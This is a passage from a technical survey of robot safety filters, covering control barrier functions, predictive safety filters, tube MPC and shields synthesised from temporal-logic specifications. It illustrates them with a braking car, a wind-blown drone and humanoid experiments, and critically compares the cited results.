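A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and solvers can find its exact minimum quickly. With a single barrier constraint and no actuator limits, the filter can use a formula instead of a solver. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives this formula, which shifts the proposed action in the direction that raises h fastest, just far enough to satisfy the constraint.

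### The car under a barrier filter

For the car, h = 2d − v² and dh/dt = −2v(1 + u). With α = 1 the inequality becomes

u ≤ h/(2v) − 1.

At 10 m and 4 m/s, h is 4 and the limit is −0.5. The car must already brake at half strength, in a state where the switching filter still allowed two passes of full acceleration. If the primary controller keeps proposing full acceleration anyway, the car moves like this:

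| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 4.00 | −0.50 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 6.31 | 3.34 | −0.78 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 3.38 | 2.49 | −0.89 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.58 | −0.94 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.63 | −0.94 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

The barrier filter's braking builds up gradually and fades out when the car has almost stopped, whereas the switching filter jumps from full acceleration to full braking. Hess and colleagues compared the two types of filter in simulation for a vehicle that coasts towards an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Their switching filter does nothing until 3.6 m before the obstacle and then brakes fully. By their formulas, the barrier filter, with α = 2, starts braking gently at 6.6 m.

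However, the filter restricts the car even well inside the safe set. At 4 m/s with α = 1, it forbids full acceleration within 16 m of the wall and coasting within 12 m, although the car needs only 8 m to stop. A larger α shortens these distances. With α = 4, the car may still accelerate fully 10 m from the wall, but the braking that follows is more abrupt.

The control loop limits how large α can be. The filter computes an action once per pass, and the motors hold it for 0.1 s. In that time h can fall by a fraction of about 0.1α, so with α above 10 it could drop below zero before the next check. In *Applied Safety Critical Control*, Gurriet (2020) varied the loop frequency and mass of a real vehicle to show when it stays safe despite such departures from the theory.

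According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), a somewhat larger set can remain invariant when a disturbance acts on the robot. If the disturbance lowers dh/dt by at most ε, h cannot fall below −ε/α, as long as the actuators can still satisfy the inequality when h is negative. The car's brakes cannot do this, because even full braking never raises h.

The safer course is to require the inequality to hold under every disturbance within the bounds. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if the set of disturbances has flat sides, the program needs only one constraint per corner. If the floor can reduce the car's braking by up to 0.1 m/s², h becomes 1.8d − v², and the car at 10 m must brake at 0.75 m/s² instead of 0.5.

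### When no action satisfies the constraints

Full braking always satisfies the inequality for the car's h, but two barrier functions can conflict even if each is valid on its own. Suppose a lorry is following the car closely, and a second barrier function, which guards against a collision from behind, allows braking of at most 0.3 m/s². The barrier function for the wall requires at least 0.5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution.

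*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts in advance when both the dynamics and the safety functions are linear. A linear program, which is easier to solve than a quadratic one, can certify that a solution exists everywhere in a region. The paper's conditions also identify conflicts that no choice of rate constants can remove.

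Many robots are not linear, so their designers have to plan for cases where the optimisation program fails. A common remedy is a slack variable, which lets the program violate the barrier constraint at a penalty. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses one in its deployed filter. The program can then return an action despite a conflict, but the safety requirement becomes a cost term, with the same weaknesses as cost terms in a planner. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) instead switches to a fallback that respects the acceleration limits but does not guarantee that the quadrotor misses the obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready for when the program fails.

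### Actions that take effect too late

The distance d would not work as the car's barrier function in place of 2d − v², because it changes at the rate −v however hard the car is braking at that instant. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so the inequality would contain no u and the filter could not use it to correct the action.

The usual solution builds a second function from the first. Let ψ = dh/dt + α₁h, and require dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ. Engineers call this a high-order control barrier function. If h is the distance, the action now appears:

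u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

The quadrotor filter just mentioned uses this construction with both constants equal to 2. For the car, the same constants would give u ≤ 4d − 4v, which allows full acceleration at 4 m/s until the car is 4.25 m from the wall, too late to stop. For the filter to stay within the car's braking strength at 4 m/s, α₁ could be at most 0.25, and the filter would then require a distance of 16 m at that speed. The function 2d − v² requires only 8 m because it takes the car's braking strength into account.

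Many walking robots and robot arms avoid the problem by treating speed as the action. The filter corrects a speed command, and a faster low-level controller makes the motors follow it. The guarantee then depends on how closely the robot tracks its commands.

### Deadlock

A filter that always picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one can stop a robot permanently. Suppose a robot's goal lies behind a long, flat wall, and the primary controller always proposes moving straight towards the goal. Near the wall, the filter removes the motion into the wall and keeps the motion along it, so the robot slides sideways until it is directly opposite the goal. There the proposed motion points straight into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. If someone pushes the robot a little way along the wall, it slides back to the same place.

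Such a deadlock is a stable resting point that exists only because of the filter. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) analyses this problem. A robot is less likely to get stuck at a round pillar than at a wall, because the pillar stops it only if it approaches exactly in line with the goal. Any offset leaves some sideways motion that carries it round the pillar.

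Deadlock doesn't violate the safety requirement, and adjusting α can't prevent it. Moving along the wall in either direction is further from the proposed action than standing still, so the program never selects it. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) changes the program so that the goal is the only resting point in the interior of the safe set. The method needs polynomial dynamics and a primary controller with a stability proof, which rules out most learned policies. Using a planner that accounts for future motion is the more general way to avoid deadlock.

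### Where the function comes from

The car's barrier function came from its stopping distance, and physics occasionally provides one for other systems too. A satellite that must not spin too fast keeps the same rotational energy while its actuators apply no torque, so Hobbs and colleagues define h as a fixed energy limit minus the current energy. Applying no torque therefore always satisfies the inequality.

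Usually, though, someone has to find a candidate function and prove that a permitted action exists in every state of its set. Sum-of-squares programming automates the search for a polynomial of fixed degree that meets the conditions. Hess and colleagues note that this method typically requires polynomial dynamics, which many real robots lack, and that functions designed by hand tend to describe a set much smaller than the largest safe set. Hsu and colleagues point out that the value function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is itself a control barrier function for the largest safe set wherever it is smooth, but computing it is again limited to about six variables. Researchers also train neural networks to approximate barrier functions, but then need other evidence that the result is valid.

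A filter can also derive its constraints from a backup controller. As in a Simplex filter with simulated backups, engineers provide the controller and a backup set, and the filter simulates the robot under that controller from the present state. It also calculates how a small change in the present state would shift each point on the simulated path. Each point then gives a linear constraint on the present action, which stops the safety margin there from shrinking faster than the rate constant allows. A similar constraint keeps the end of the path in the backup set.

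Simulated full braking stops the car at a distance of d − v²/2 from the wall, which is h/2. Limiting how fast this distance may shrink again requires braking at 0.5 m/s², even though the filter has no formula for the safe set. Earlier points on the path add further constraints, and the strictest requires braking at 0.54 m/s².

The calculation requires a smooth backup controller, so Hobbs and colleagues replace abrupt limits on the action with smooth ones. Gurriet applied the method to a Segway, an industrial arm, a quadrotor and a lower-body exoskeleton. For these machines, a backup controller is much easier to find than a formula.

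### A humanoid at a switch panel

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arms to operate one of two neighbouring switches on a wall. The filter had to keep the tool on the robot's wrist at least 5 cm from the other switch and the wall.

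Before each set of trials, the robot's head camera measured the scene, and software represented the obstacles as boxes. The quadratic program computed the speeds of 14 arm joints under 76 linear constraints. The loop ran at a nominal 50 Hz, and each margin could shrink by at most 35% per step. If the tool reached the 5 cm boundary and the operator kept pushing, the arm returned to its starting position.

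In each of twelve rounds, the operator first tried to work the chosen switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one. The tool never touched the wrong switch. The operator worked the chosen switch in ten rounds and attributed the two failures to the arm's reach. The filter changed 8% of the commands at one standing position and 27% at another, closer to the wall. Solving the program took about 0.5 milliseconds on average and at most 2.5.

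The commanded position never came closer than the 5 cm limit, but the arm lagged slightly and came as close as 49.04 mm. That error of about 1 mm is small compared with the 5 cm margin. A more serious flaw appeared when the tool moved past the edge of a box and the software could no longer construct the constraints. The arm froze for 61 seconds, until the operator commanded it to move back.

These results show that a barrier filter can run on a complicated robot without interfering with its task. They are weaker evidence of how often the filter fails. A filter that failed in one round out of five would still complete twelve rounds without failing about 7% of the time, and the hardware test had no unfiltered runs for comparison. In a separate simulation of pressing a button, unfiltered commands led to forbidden contact in four of nine runs, and a more detailed version of the filter prevented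 all such contact.

### Optimising a whole plan

A predictive safety filter chooses actions u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) for the next N steps. It minimises ‖u₀ − u_des‖² under these constraints:

- each predicted state follows from the previous one by the dynamics;
- every state on the way stays outside the failure set, and every action within the actuator limits;
- the last state lies in the backup set.

The robot carries out u₀, and the filter solves the problem again from the new state. The objective includes only the first action. The rest of the plan proves that the robot can still reach safety. Model predictive control, a standard form of receding-horizon planning, solves almost the same problem but with the task as its objective.

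For the car, the backup set can be all states in which it is standing still in front of the wall. Like the switching filter, the predictive filter accepts the first two proposals of full acceleration and rejects the third. The switching filter would then brake fully, but the predictive filter chooses the action closest to the proposal that still allows the car to stop in time. This is −0.14 m/s², which is very light braking. From then on, the car must brake fully, and it stops with no distance to spare. Engineers would normally add a safety margin.

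The plan needs 42 steps to reach the backup set from 4.2 m/s. In Hess and colleagues' example, a 1.5 s horizon and 5 m/s² braking limit the vehicle to 7.5 m/s. Within that limit, the filter behaves much like the least restrictive switching filter, even though it isn't given the largest safe set.

*Shield-Loco* (2026) found a similar benefit on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, where a predictive filter moved the planned footholds away from objects on the floor. With a longer horizon, the filter intervened less aggressively. A separate policy ran 50 times a second to keep the robot balanced, so a slow optimisation did not make it fall.

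*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the whole problem is again a quadratic program when the dynamics and constraints are linear. Nonlinear dynamics make the problem much harder, and the solver may take too long or fail to find a plan even when one exists.

### When no new plan arrives

As in Black-Box Simplex, the filter stores its last valid plan and follows it to the backup set whenever the solver returns nothing. Hsu and colleagues add that the stored plan gives the solver a good starting point for its next search.

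This works only if the backup set is safe and the world has not changed since the filter made the plan. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) deals with safe sets that are approximate because a neural network learned them. Its planner moves the safe-set constraint along the horizon instead of always imposing it at the end, and starts a safe abort procedure when it detects a possible violation. The method ran on a real six-joint arm. Some constraint violations still occurred in the tests, which the paper attributes to assumptions about the safe set that are hard to verify in practice.

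### A tube around the plan

A real robot drifts from its plan, and a fixed list of commands cannot correct the drift. Tube model predictive control adds a feedback controller that steers the robot back towards the plan. This keeps the possible deviations within a bounded region around the plan, called the tube.

The filter plans for a robot without disturbances but tightens the constraints so that the whole tube stays safe. It also reserves some actuator strength for the feedback controller. Suppose the floor can weaken the car's braking by 0.1 m/s², and feedback keeps the car within 0.3 m of its planned position. A plan may then use only 0.9 m/s² of braking and must stop 0.3 m short of the wall. From 4 m/s, the car needs 9.2 m including that margin, so at 10 m from the wall it has 0.8 m to spare instead of 2 m.

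The first safety filters of this kind, by Wabersich and others, were for robots with linear dynamics and a bounded disturbance added at each step. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses a learned model in which the next state is a network's prediction plus a bounded error. The error's size depends on the state and action, so the filter can keep a larger margin where the network predicts poorly. If the true error exceeds the bound, the robot may leave the tube.

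### Computing the tracking error in advance

Two related methods do most of the work on disturbances before deployment. Hsu and colleagues describe both.

Reachability-based Trajectory Design starts with a family of trajectories that differ in a few parameters, each with a controller that follows it. For each trajectory, engineers compute in advance every position the robot could occupy, given its tracking errors. As the robot moves, the planner rules out all parameter values for which the robot might hit something before it stops, then picks the remaining values that best suit the task.

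The car's family of manoeuvres might be "speed up to p, then brake to a standstill", with p as the only parameter. From 4 m/s, the manoeuvre covers p² − 8 metres, so with 10 m available, p can be at most 4.24 m/s. If the tracking error can reach half a metre, the limit drops to 4.18 m/s. Searching over one number is very fast, but it cannot find a manoeuvre outside the family.

FaSTrack plans with a simple model of the robot, such as a point that can change direction instantly, and uses a detailed model to describe how the real robot moves. Before deployment, engineers solve a pursuit game in which the detailed model chases the simple one. The solution gives the greatest distance the real robot can stray from the point, and a controller that keeps it within that distance. The planner must keep the point at least that far from every obstacle. Almost any fast planner will work, but a very agile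 point makes the distance large, and the planner may then find no path through a doorway.

### Planned safety on real robots

Bena, Bahati and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids*, combined the two ideas. Their planner requires the barrier function to keep at least a fixed fraction of its value from each step of the plan to the next, instead of using a backup set at the end of the horizon. It also minimises the distance to a goal rather than to a proposed action, so it is closer to a planner with safety constraints than to a pure filter.

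An overhead camera separated free floor from obstacles. A computer then solved Poisson's equation to produce a smooth function that is zero at the obstacles' edges and positive between them. This took 20 to 100 milliseconds. The planner used a three-variable model of position and heading, and replanned 100 times a second.

The researchers threw a ball at a Go2 and at a G1 carrying a long load, and both robots turned as they stepped aside, which reduced the distance they had to move. In a second test, a person steered the G1 for 100 seconds towards a gap that was too narrow for the load at the robot's normal heading. The planner turned the robot sideways and took it through. A method that treated the robot as a circle would have deadlocked at the gap.

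The second test is good evidence that looking ahead can prevent some deadlocks. It is weaker evidence of safety because it was a single run, with perception and computation done outside the robot. The report also describes the barrier function as positive for most of the 100 seconds, which is less than the theory guarantees.

*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested a planner that uses a trained safety value function as a constraint. On a seven-joint arm carrying weights past an obstacle, the planner kept the arm safe in 80% of trials, compared with 40% for a baseline with a safety filter and 30% for ordinary model predictive control. The constraint seems to help considerably, but the method is far from guaranteeing safety. It failed in one trial out of five even though the arm moved slowly and its load was only slightly heavier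 than the one used in training.

### Choosing between a formula and a plan

The car shows how the methods differ:

| Filter | Computed at each step | Coasting at 4 m/s forbidden within | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function with a known formula, α = 1 | One action | 12 m | A valid h that accounts for the actuators |
| Barrier function from a backup, α = 1 | A simulated path, then one action | 12 m | A smooth backup controller and a backup set |
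| Predictive filter | A plan of more than 40 actions | 8.4 m | A backup set and a model accurate over the whole plan |

The difference in computation grows with the number of joints. For 14 joints, a barrier filter computes 14 numbers per step, whereas a predictive filter with a 30-step horizon computes 420, usually under nonlinear constraints. The barrier filter's extra caution comes from α, which engineers can raise as far as the loop rate and passenger comfort allow. A poor choice of h does more harm, because no value of α can enlarge the safe set that h describes. A predictive filter can start from a very small backup set and extend it by planning.

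A barrier filter is the better choice if engineers already have a valid barrier function with a large safe set, because it needs less computation and intervenes more smoothly. Otherwise, a predictive filter is usually easier to design, provided that the computer can solve each optimisation problem in time and the model stays accurate for several seconds ahead.

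## Shields computed from a logical specification

The filters described so far require an engineer to find a barrier function, a backup controller or a backup set for each robot. For a shield, the engineer supplies a requirement in temporal logic and a finite model of the robot's surroundings, and a program computes the shield from them. This is possible because the program can check every state of a finite model. The main difficulty is making the model small enough to check.

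### A small model of the surroundings

Much of a robot's state is irrelevant to safety. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) give the example of a delivery drone and suggest leaving out features such as the temperature and the drone's destination, which don't affect whether it hits a building.

Leaving out details that don't affect safety can make the model much smaller. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) includes a test problem based on Pac-Man, in which the player collects coins and avoids a ghost. The map has 28 free cells, so for each position of player and ghost there are up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) arrangements of coins. The coins affect the score but not safety, and without them the model has 4,624 states.

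Distances and speeds are continuous, so the model has to group them into ranges. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that it must include everything the real surroundings could do and may include more.

The program then combines the model with the safety automaton for the requirement, so each state also records how far a temporal rule has progressed. In another test problem from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, a robot moves on a grid of 225 cells. If it steps on a bomb, it must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more step. The automaton for this rule has 22 states, so the combined model has 225 × 22 = 4,950 states.

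Finally, the program treats the environment as an opponent, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It deletes the probabilities from the Markov decision process and lets the opponent choose among the possible outcomes. The robot wins this "safety game" if it never enters an unsafe state. A one-in-a-million outcome then counts as much as a likely one, but engineers don't need data on how often each occurs.

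### A drone beside a building

In Koenighofer and colleagues' example, a drone moves from cell to cell in a wind from the southwest. If it flies north, a gust may carry it northeast instead. We can work through a small version with columns numbered 1 to 5 from west to east and rows lettered from south to north, starting at A. A building fills cells 5A to 5D, row E and everything north of it are clear, and the wind is too strong for the drone to fly south or west.

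If the drone flies north from 3A, the opponent decides whether it arrives in 3B or 4B. If it flies east, it arrives in 4A or 4B. A cell is dangerous if the opponent can eventually force a crash from it, whatever the drone does. The program finds these cells by working backwards. It starts with a set containing only the building, and in each round it adds every cell where each of the drone's actions has at least one outcome already in the set.

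1. Round one adds 4A, 4B and 4C. From 4A, for example, both north and east can end in 5B. Cell 4D stays out because flying north from there leads to 4E or 5E, above the building.
2. Round two adds 3A and 3B. From 3B, north can end in 4C, and east ends in 4B or 4C.
3. Round three adds 2A, because north can end in 3B, and east ends in 3A or 3B.
4. Round four adds nothing, so the program stops.

The result is a table of allowed actions, with the round in which the program found each dangerous cell:

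| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | North, east | North, east | North, east | North | Building |
| C | North, east | North, east | North | Dangerous (1) | Building |
| B | North, east | North | Dangerous (2) | Dangerous (1) | Building |
| A | North | Dangerous (3) | Dangerous (2) | Dangerous (1) | Building |

Cell 2A is three columns from the building, but three gusts in a row would carry a drone flying north through 3B and 4C into 5D. The cells that are neither dangerous nor part of the building form the winning region. In each of these cells, the drone has an action that keeps it in the region whatever the opponent does.

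This table is the whole shield, and using it in flight only takes a lookup. The time to compute the table grows in proportion to the size of the game. If the drone's starting cell is dangerous, no shield exists, and the engineers have to relax the requirement or change the starting point.

### Correctness and minimum interference

A shield should meet two requirements. Correctness means that the robot never violates the specification, whichever policy proposes the actions. Minimum interference means that the shield blocks only actions that could endanger safety, so a policy that is already safe runs unchanged.

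The drone's table meets both. It is correct because every listed action leads only to cells in the winning region, and each of those cells has at least one listed action. It interferes as little as possible because every missing action could take the drone into a cell from which the opponent can force a crash. A table that listed only "north" for every cell in the winning region would also be correct, but it would needlessly forbid flying east from 1B.

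### Before the agent or after it

A pre-shield, like the delivery robot's, lists the safe actions before the agent chooses one. A post-shield uses the same table to replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

A pre-shield lets the agent pick the safe action that best suits its task, but the agent's software must be able to accept a list of safe actions. Koenighofer and colleagues note that several common learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept such a list.

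A post-shield works with any agent, but someone has to decide which action it substitutes for an unsafe one. It could use a fixed action such as braking, the safe action most similar to the proposed one, or the next safe action in the agent's ranking. The choice doesn't affect correctness, but it can affect how well the robot performs and how quickly it learns.

### The winning region and the safe set

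The winning region is the largest safe set of control theory, computed on a finite model. If the margin in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is 0 in unsafe states and 1 elsewhere, each step of the recursion finds the same dangerous states as one round of the drone's program. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, give "safe" and "controllable" regions as other names for winning regions. Minimum interference corresponds to a least restrictive filter.

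The difference comes from rounding. Suppose a shield for the car divides the distance to the wall into cells 1 m wide, and the car chooses an action once a second. Under full braking from 4 m/s, the car travels 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 m in successive seconds. A car between 9 and 10 m from the wall will be between 5.5 and 6.5 m away after one second. That range overlaps two cells, and the opponent picks the one nearer the wall, from 5 to 6 m. Rounding therefore takes half a metre off the modelled distance in each second of braking, so the shield requires 10 m at 4 m/s, while the formula for h requires 8 m.

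Narrower cells would reduce this loss but make the model larger. The advantage of this method is that the same algorithm can handle a rule about valves, doors or deadlines as easily as one about distance, and nobody has to guess the shape of the safe set.

### Accepting a small risk

Sometimes no action is safe against every possible opponent. For example, another aircraft that behaves erratically enough could always hit a drone. Assuming that sensors can fail at every step may likewise leave the robot with no safe action, but assuming that they never fail is too optimistic.

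A probabilistic shield keeps the probabilities and blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold. The risk of taking action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, h is the horizon in steps, and p(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the remaining steps that any policy can achieve. The calculation therefore assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible after this one action.

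Without a horizon, the small risks at each step could add up until the shield blocked nearly every action. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

Suppose a gust diverts the drone on 10% of its moves, independently each time. The safest available action then has the following risk in each dangerous cell:

| Cell | Lowest risk of a crash |
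|---|---|
| 4A | 27.1% |
| 4B | 19.0% |
| 4C | 10.0% |
| 3A | 2.8% |
| 3B | 1.0% |
| 2A | 0.1% |

With a threshold of 5%, the drone may now pass through 2A, 3A and 3B. A horizon of two steps would make 2A look risk-free, because a crash from there takes three moves.

In a simulation by Koenighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5% chance of displacing a drone, and the horizon was 20 steps. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to take a long route around a building. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, but slightly farther from them than a drone without a shield.

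If the robot ends up in a state where every action exceeds the threshold, the shield needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the least risky action.

### A limit of 0.1 over four steps

Keeping each action below the threshold does not keep the whole run below it. Koenighofer and colleagues show this with a thought experiment, in which the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1. The agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, and it meets the limit if it takes B at most once. To put numbers on it, suppose that A is harmless and each B has a 10% chance of ending in a bad state. The agent has taken one step and survived. There are three possible answers to whether the shield should now allow B:

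- Yes, because if the agent takes only A afterwards, the risk from this point on is 10%.
- Only if the agent did not take B on the first step, because taking it twice has a total risk of 19%.
- No.

Koenighofer and colleagues choose "yes". Under the second answer, the shield would block actions because of earlier risks that turned out well, and they note that such methods tend to be cautious and hard to compute. A flat "no" works in this example, but in general it can leave the agent with no allowed action even though safe policies exist.

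The drawback of allowing B is that the same reasoning allows it at every step. An agent that takes B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, although the shield approved each action. This may be acceptable if the threshold is meant to limit the risk of each decision, but not if the operator wants at most one mission in ten to fail.

### Keeping the total below the limit

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study shields that limit the risk of the whole run. Their "optimistic" shield keeps a running total of risk. At each step, it adds the probability of getting that far multiplied by the extra risk of the chosen action compared with the safest one. In the thought experiment, the first B adds 0.1. The agent survives to take a second B 90% of the time, so the second B would add 0.09. The total of 0.19 would exceed the limit,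 so the shield blocks the second B.

This works when events follow a single path, but not when they branch. Suppose a robot's first move takes it to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. In each room, one action is harmless and the other always ends in failure, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, whichever room it is, fails half the time, which is just within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails.

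Suppose a robot in room 1 proposes the fatal action. Minimum interference requires the shield to allow it, since the policy may behave harmlessly in room 2. The same reasoning applies in room 2, so the shield allows both fatal actions, and the policy that always fails runs unchanged. The shield observes only the current run, but the risk also depends on what the policy would have done in the other room.

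Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model for which no shield has both correctness and minimum interference. With a limit of zero, a shield can have both, as the drone's table does.

A shield therefore cannot both keep the total within the limit and allow every safe policy. The optimistic shield assumes the policy would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It never blocks a safe policy, but it can let the total exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths and is always correct, but in the experiments it allowed only the actions that a zero-risk shield would allow.

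The more useful option is to choose in advance which risks to allow. In the two-room example, a shield can allow the fatal action in room 1 and block it in room 2, or the reverse. Heck and colleagues call a correct shield "saturated" if letting any additional policy run unchanged would make it unsafe. A model usually has many saturated shields, and none is best for every policy.

The program works toward such a shield step by step, using records of what the agent tends to do. It starts with the zero-risk shield and goes through the recorded decisions one at a time. For each one, it calculates the worst possible total risk if the shield also allowed that decision, and adds the decision only if the total stays within the limit. The order matters because allowing an unimportant risk early in the log can leave too little room under the limit for a valuable one later.

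The program can also build the shield while the robot is working. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode onwards. Updating the shield during an episode would recreate the earlier problem, because a robot that had reached room 1 or room 2 would then be allowed to take the action that is fatal in that room.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on two simulated drone deliveries, with models of 1,859 and about 87,000 states. These are the results for an agent that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%:

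| Shield | Failures, smaller model | Actions allowed | Failures, larger model | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | All | 91.2% | All |
| Zero risk | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Each action judged afresh | 24.0% | All | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Built while working | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |

In the larger model, the shields with a guarantee allowed several times as many actions as the zero-risk shield. The shield that judged each action separately had fewer failures and intervened less often than those shields. But in the smaller model it never intervened, and the agent exceeded the limit. That shield's one setting is hard to tune, so an engineer would have to test each combination of model and agent to know which result to expect.

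The extra computation is manageable. On the larger model, the shield built during operation handled about 900 decisions a second in an experimental Python program, and no shield needed more than 500 MB of extra memory.

### Probabilities estimated from samples

All these risk calculations assume that the transition probabilities are known, but engineers usually have to estimate them. If gusts diverted the drone on 10 of 100 test moves, the estimate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%.

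Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute a shield for the whole interval, using a robust Markov decision process in which an opponent picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. For the drone in cell 3A, the lowest risk is 2.8% if gusts divert exactly 10% of moves. At 17.6%, the upper end of the interval, the risk rises to 8.2%, so a robust shield with a 5% threshold would classify 3A as dangerous. If gusts diverted 10% of 10,000 test moves, the upper end would be 10.6% and the risk 3.1%, so the shield would allow the cell. In practice the intervals have to be somewhat wider, because all of them must hold at once.

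Their shield also limits the total risk, and they prove that under mild assumptions it is correct and close to minimally restrictive. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the agent gives this shield more information. Along with each action, the agent must divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. In the two-room example, before entering either room, the agent could assign a budget of 100% to room 1 and none to room 2, which averages to the permitted 50%. The shield would then allow the fatal action in room 1 and block it in room 2.

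They tested the method on six simulated problems, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. When samples were few, shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed the required level of safety, while the robust shields met it. Each measured success rate came from only 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs. That is too few to confirm a target such as 99%, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

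With very little data, the method sometimes produced no shield, because the intervals were too wide to show that any policy met the limit. An outcome that never occurs in the samples may still be possible, so engineers must either list the possible transitions themselves or assume a minimum probability for each.

### When the robot cannot observe everything

A robot with a limited view may not be able to tell which state it is in. Carr, Junges and colleagues handle this by tracking the set of all states the robot could be in. After each action, the software computes every state that could follow from any state in the set, then discards those that do not fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result is also in the winning region.

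If fog prevents the drone from telling whether it is in 2C or 3C, the shield lets it fly only north, because flying east from 3C could take it into 4C. The robot can also act to reduce its uncertainty. In one test problem, an agent had to reach a door without being caught by a faster robot. When the shield blocked two of its moves, the agent scanned the area instead.

This method needs a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. In six simulated problems, an unshielded learner violated the safety requirement in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and a shielded learner never did. Because the simulations matched the shield's model, the results confirm that the software works as proved, but they don't show that the model would fit a real robot.

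A shield that only avoids bad states could leave the robot with no allowed action. Carr and colleagues therefore also require that the robot can still reach its goal. The shield cannot force the robot to go there, but a robot that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually arrive.

The main difficulty is size. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, so 20 states already give over a million.

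### Building a shield in parts

One remedy is to divide the model. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits a map into quadrants and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can block a step into danger there. If the robot could be in either of two quadrants, it may take only the actions that both shields allow.

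Dividing the computation into parts reduced its time from 1,510 to 213 seconds on a problem with 10,368 states. On one with 49,235 states, computing a single shield exceeded the time limit of about 28 hours, while the divided version took 77 minutes. The paper's figures don't support its claim of an improvement of two orders of magnitude. Where it gives both sizes, the largest problem solved in parts was at most about five times as large as the largest solved whole. The researchers also chose the divisions by hand, to suit maps that split neatly.

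### TempestPy

Until recently, using a shield also took a lot of programming. Tempest, a program that computes probabilistic shields, produced a table that users had to connect to their learning software themselves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection for them. It works with Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments.

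The user gives TempestPy a model, a safety property, a threshold and a function that translates observations into the model's states. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training. It can then act as a pre-shield or a post-shield. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield allows only the least risky ones. For simple grid worlds, a companion library generates the model.

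In one demonstration, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept it further from the lava, and it rarely fell in. In another demonstration, a shield with a threshold of zero kept the agent away from a patrolling opponent. TempestPy evaluates each action separately, so a 1% threshold limits the risk of each decision, but the risk over a whole run can be higher.

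The library makes shields much easier to try, but users still have to write the model for anything other than a grid world. The library also stores every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small models.

### How large a model can be

The manageable size depends on what the shield has to guarantee:

| Type of shield | Largest model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observed, favourable cases | Billions of states | Koenighofer and colleagues, citing work from 2020 |
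| Limit on the total risk | About 87,000 states | Heck and colleagues |
| Probabilities estimated from samples | 4,950 states | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues |
| Partly observed, built in parts | 49,235 states | Carr and colleagues |

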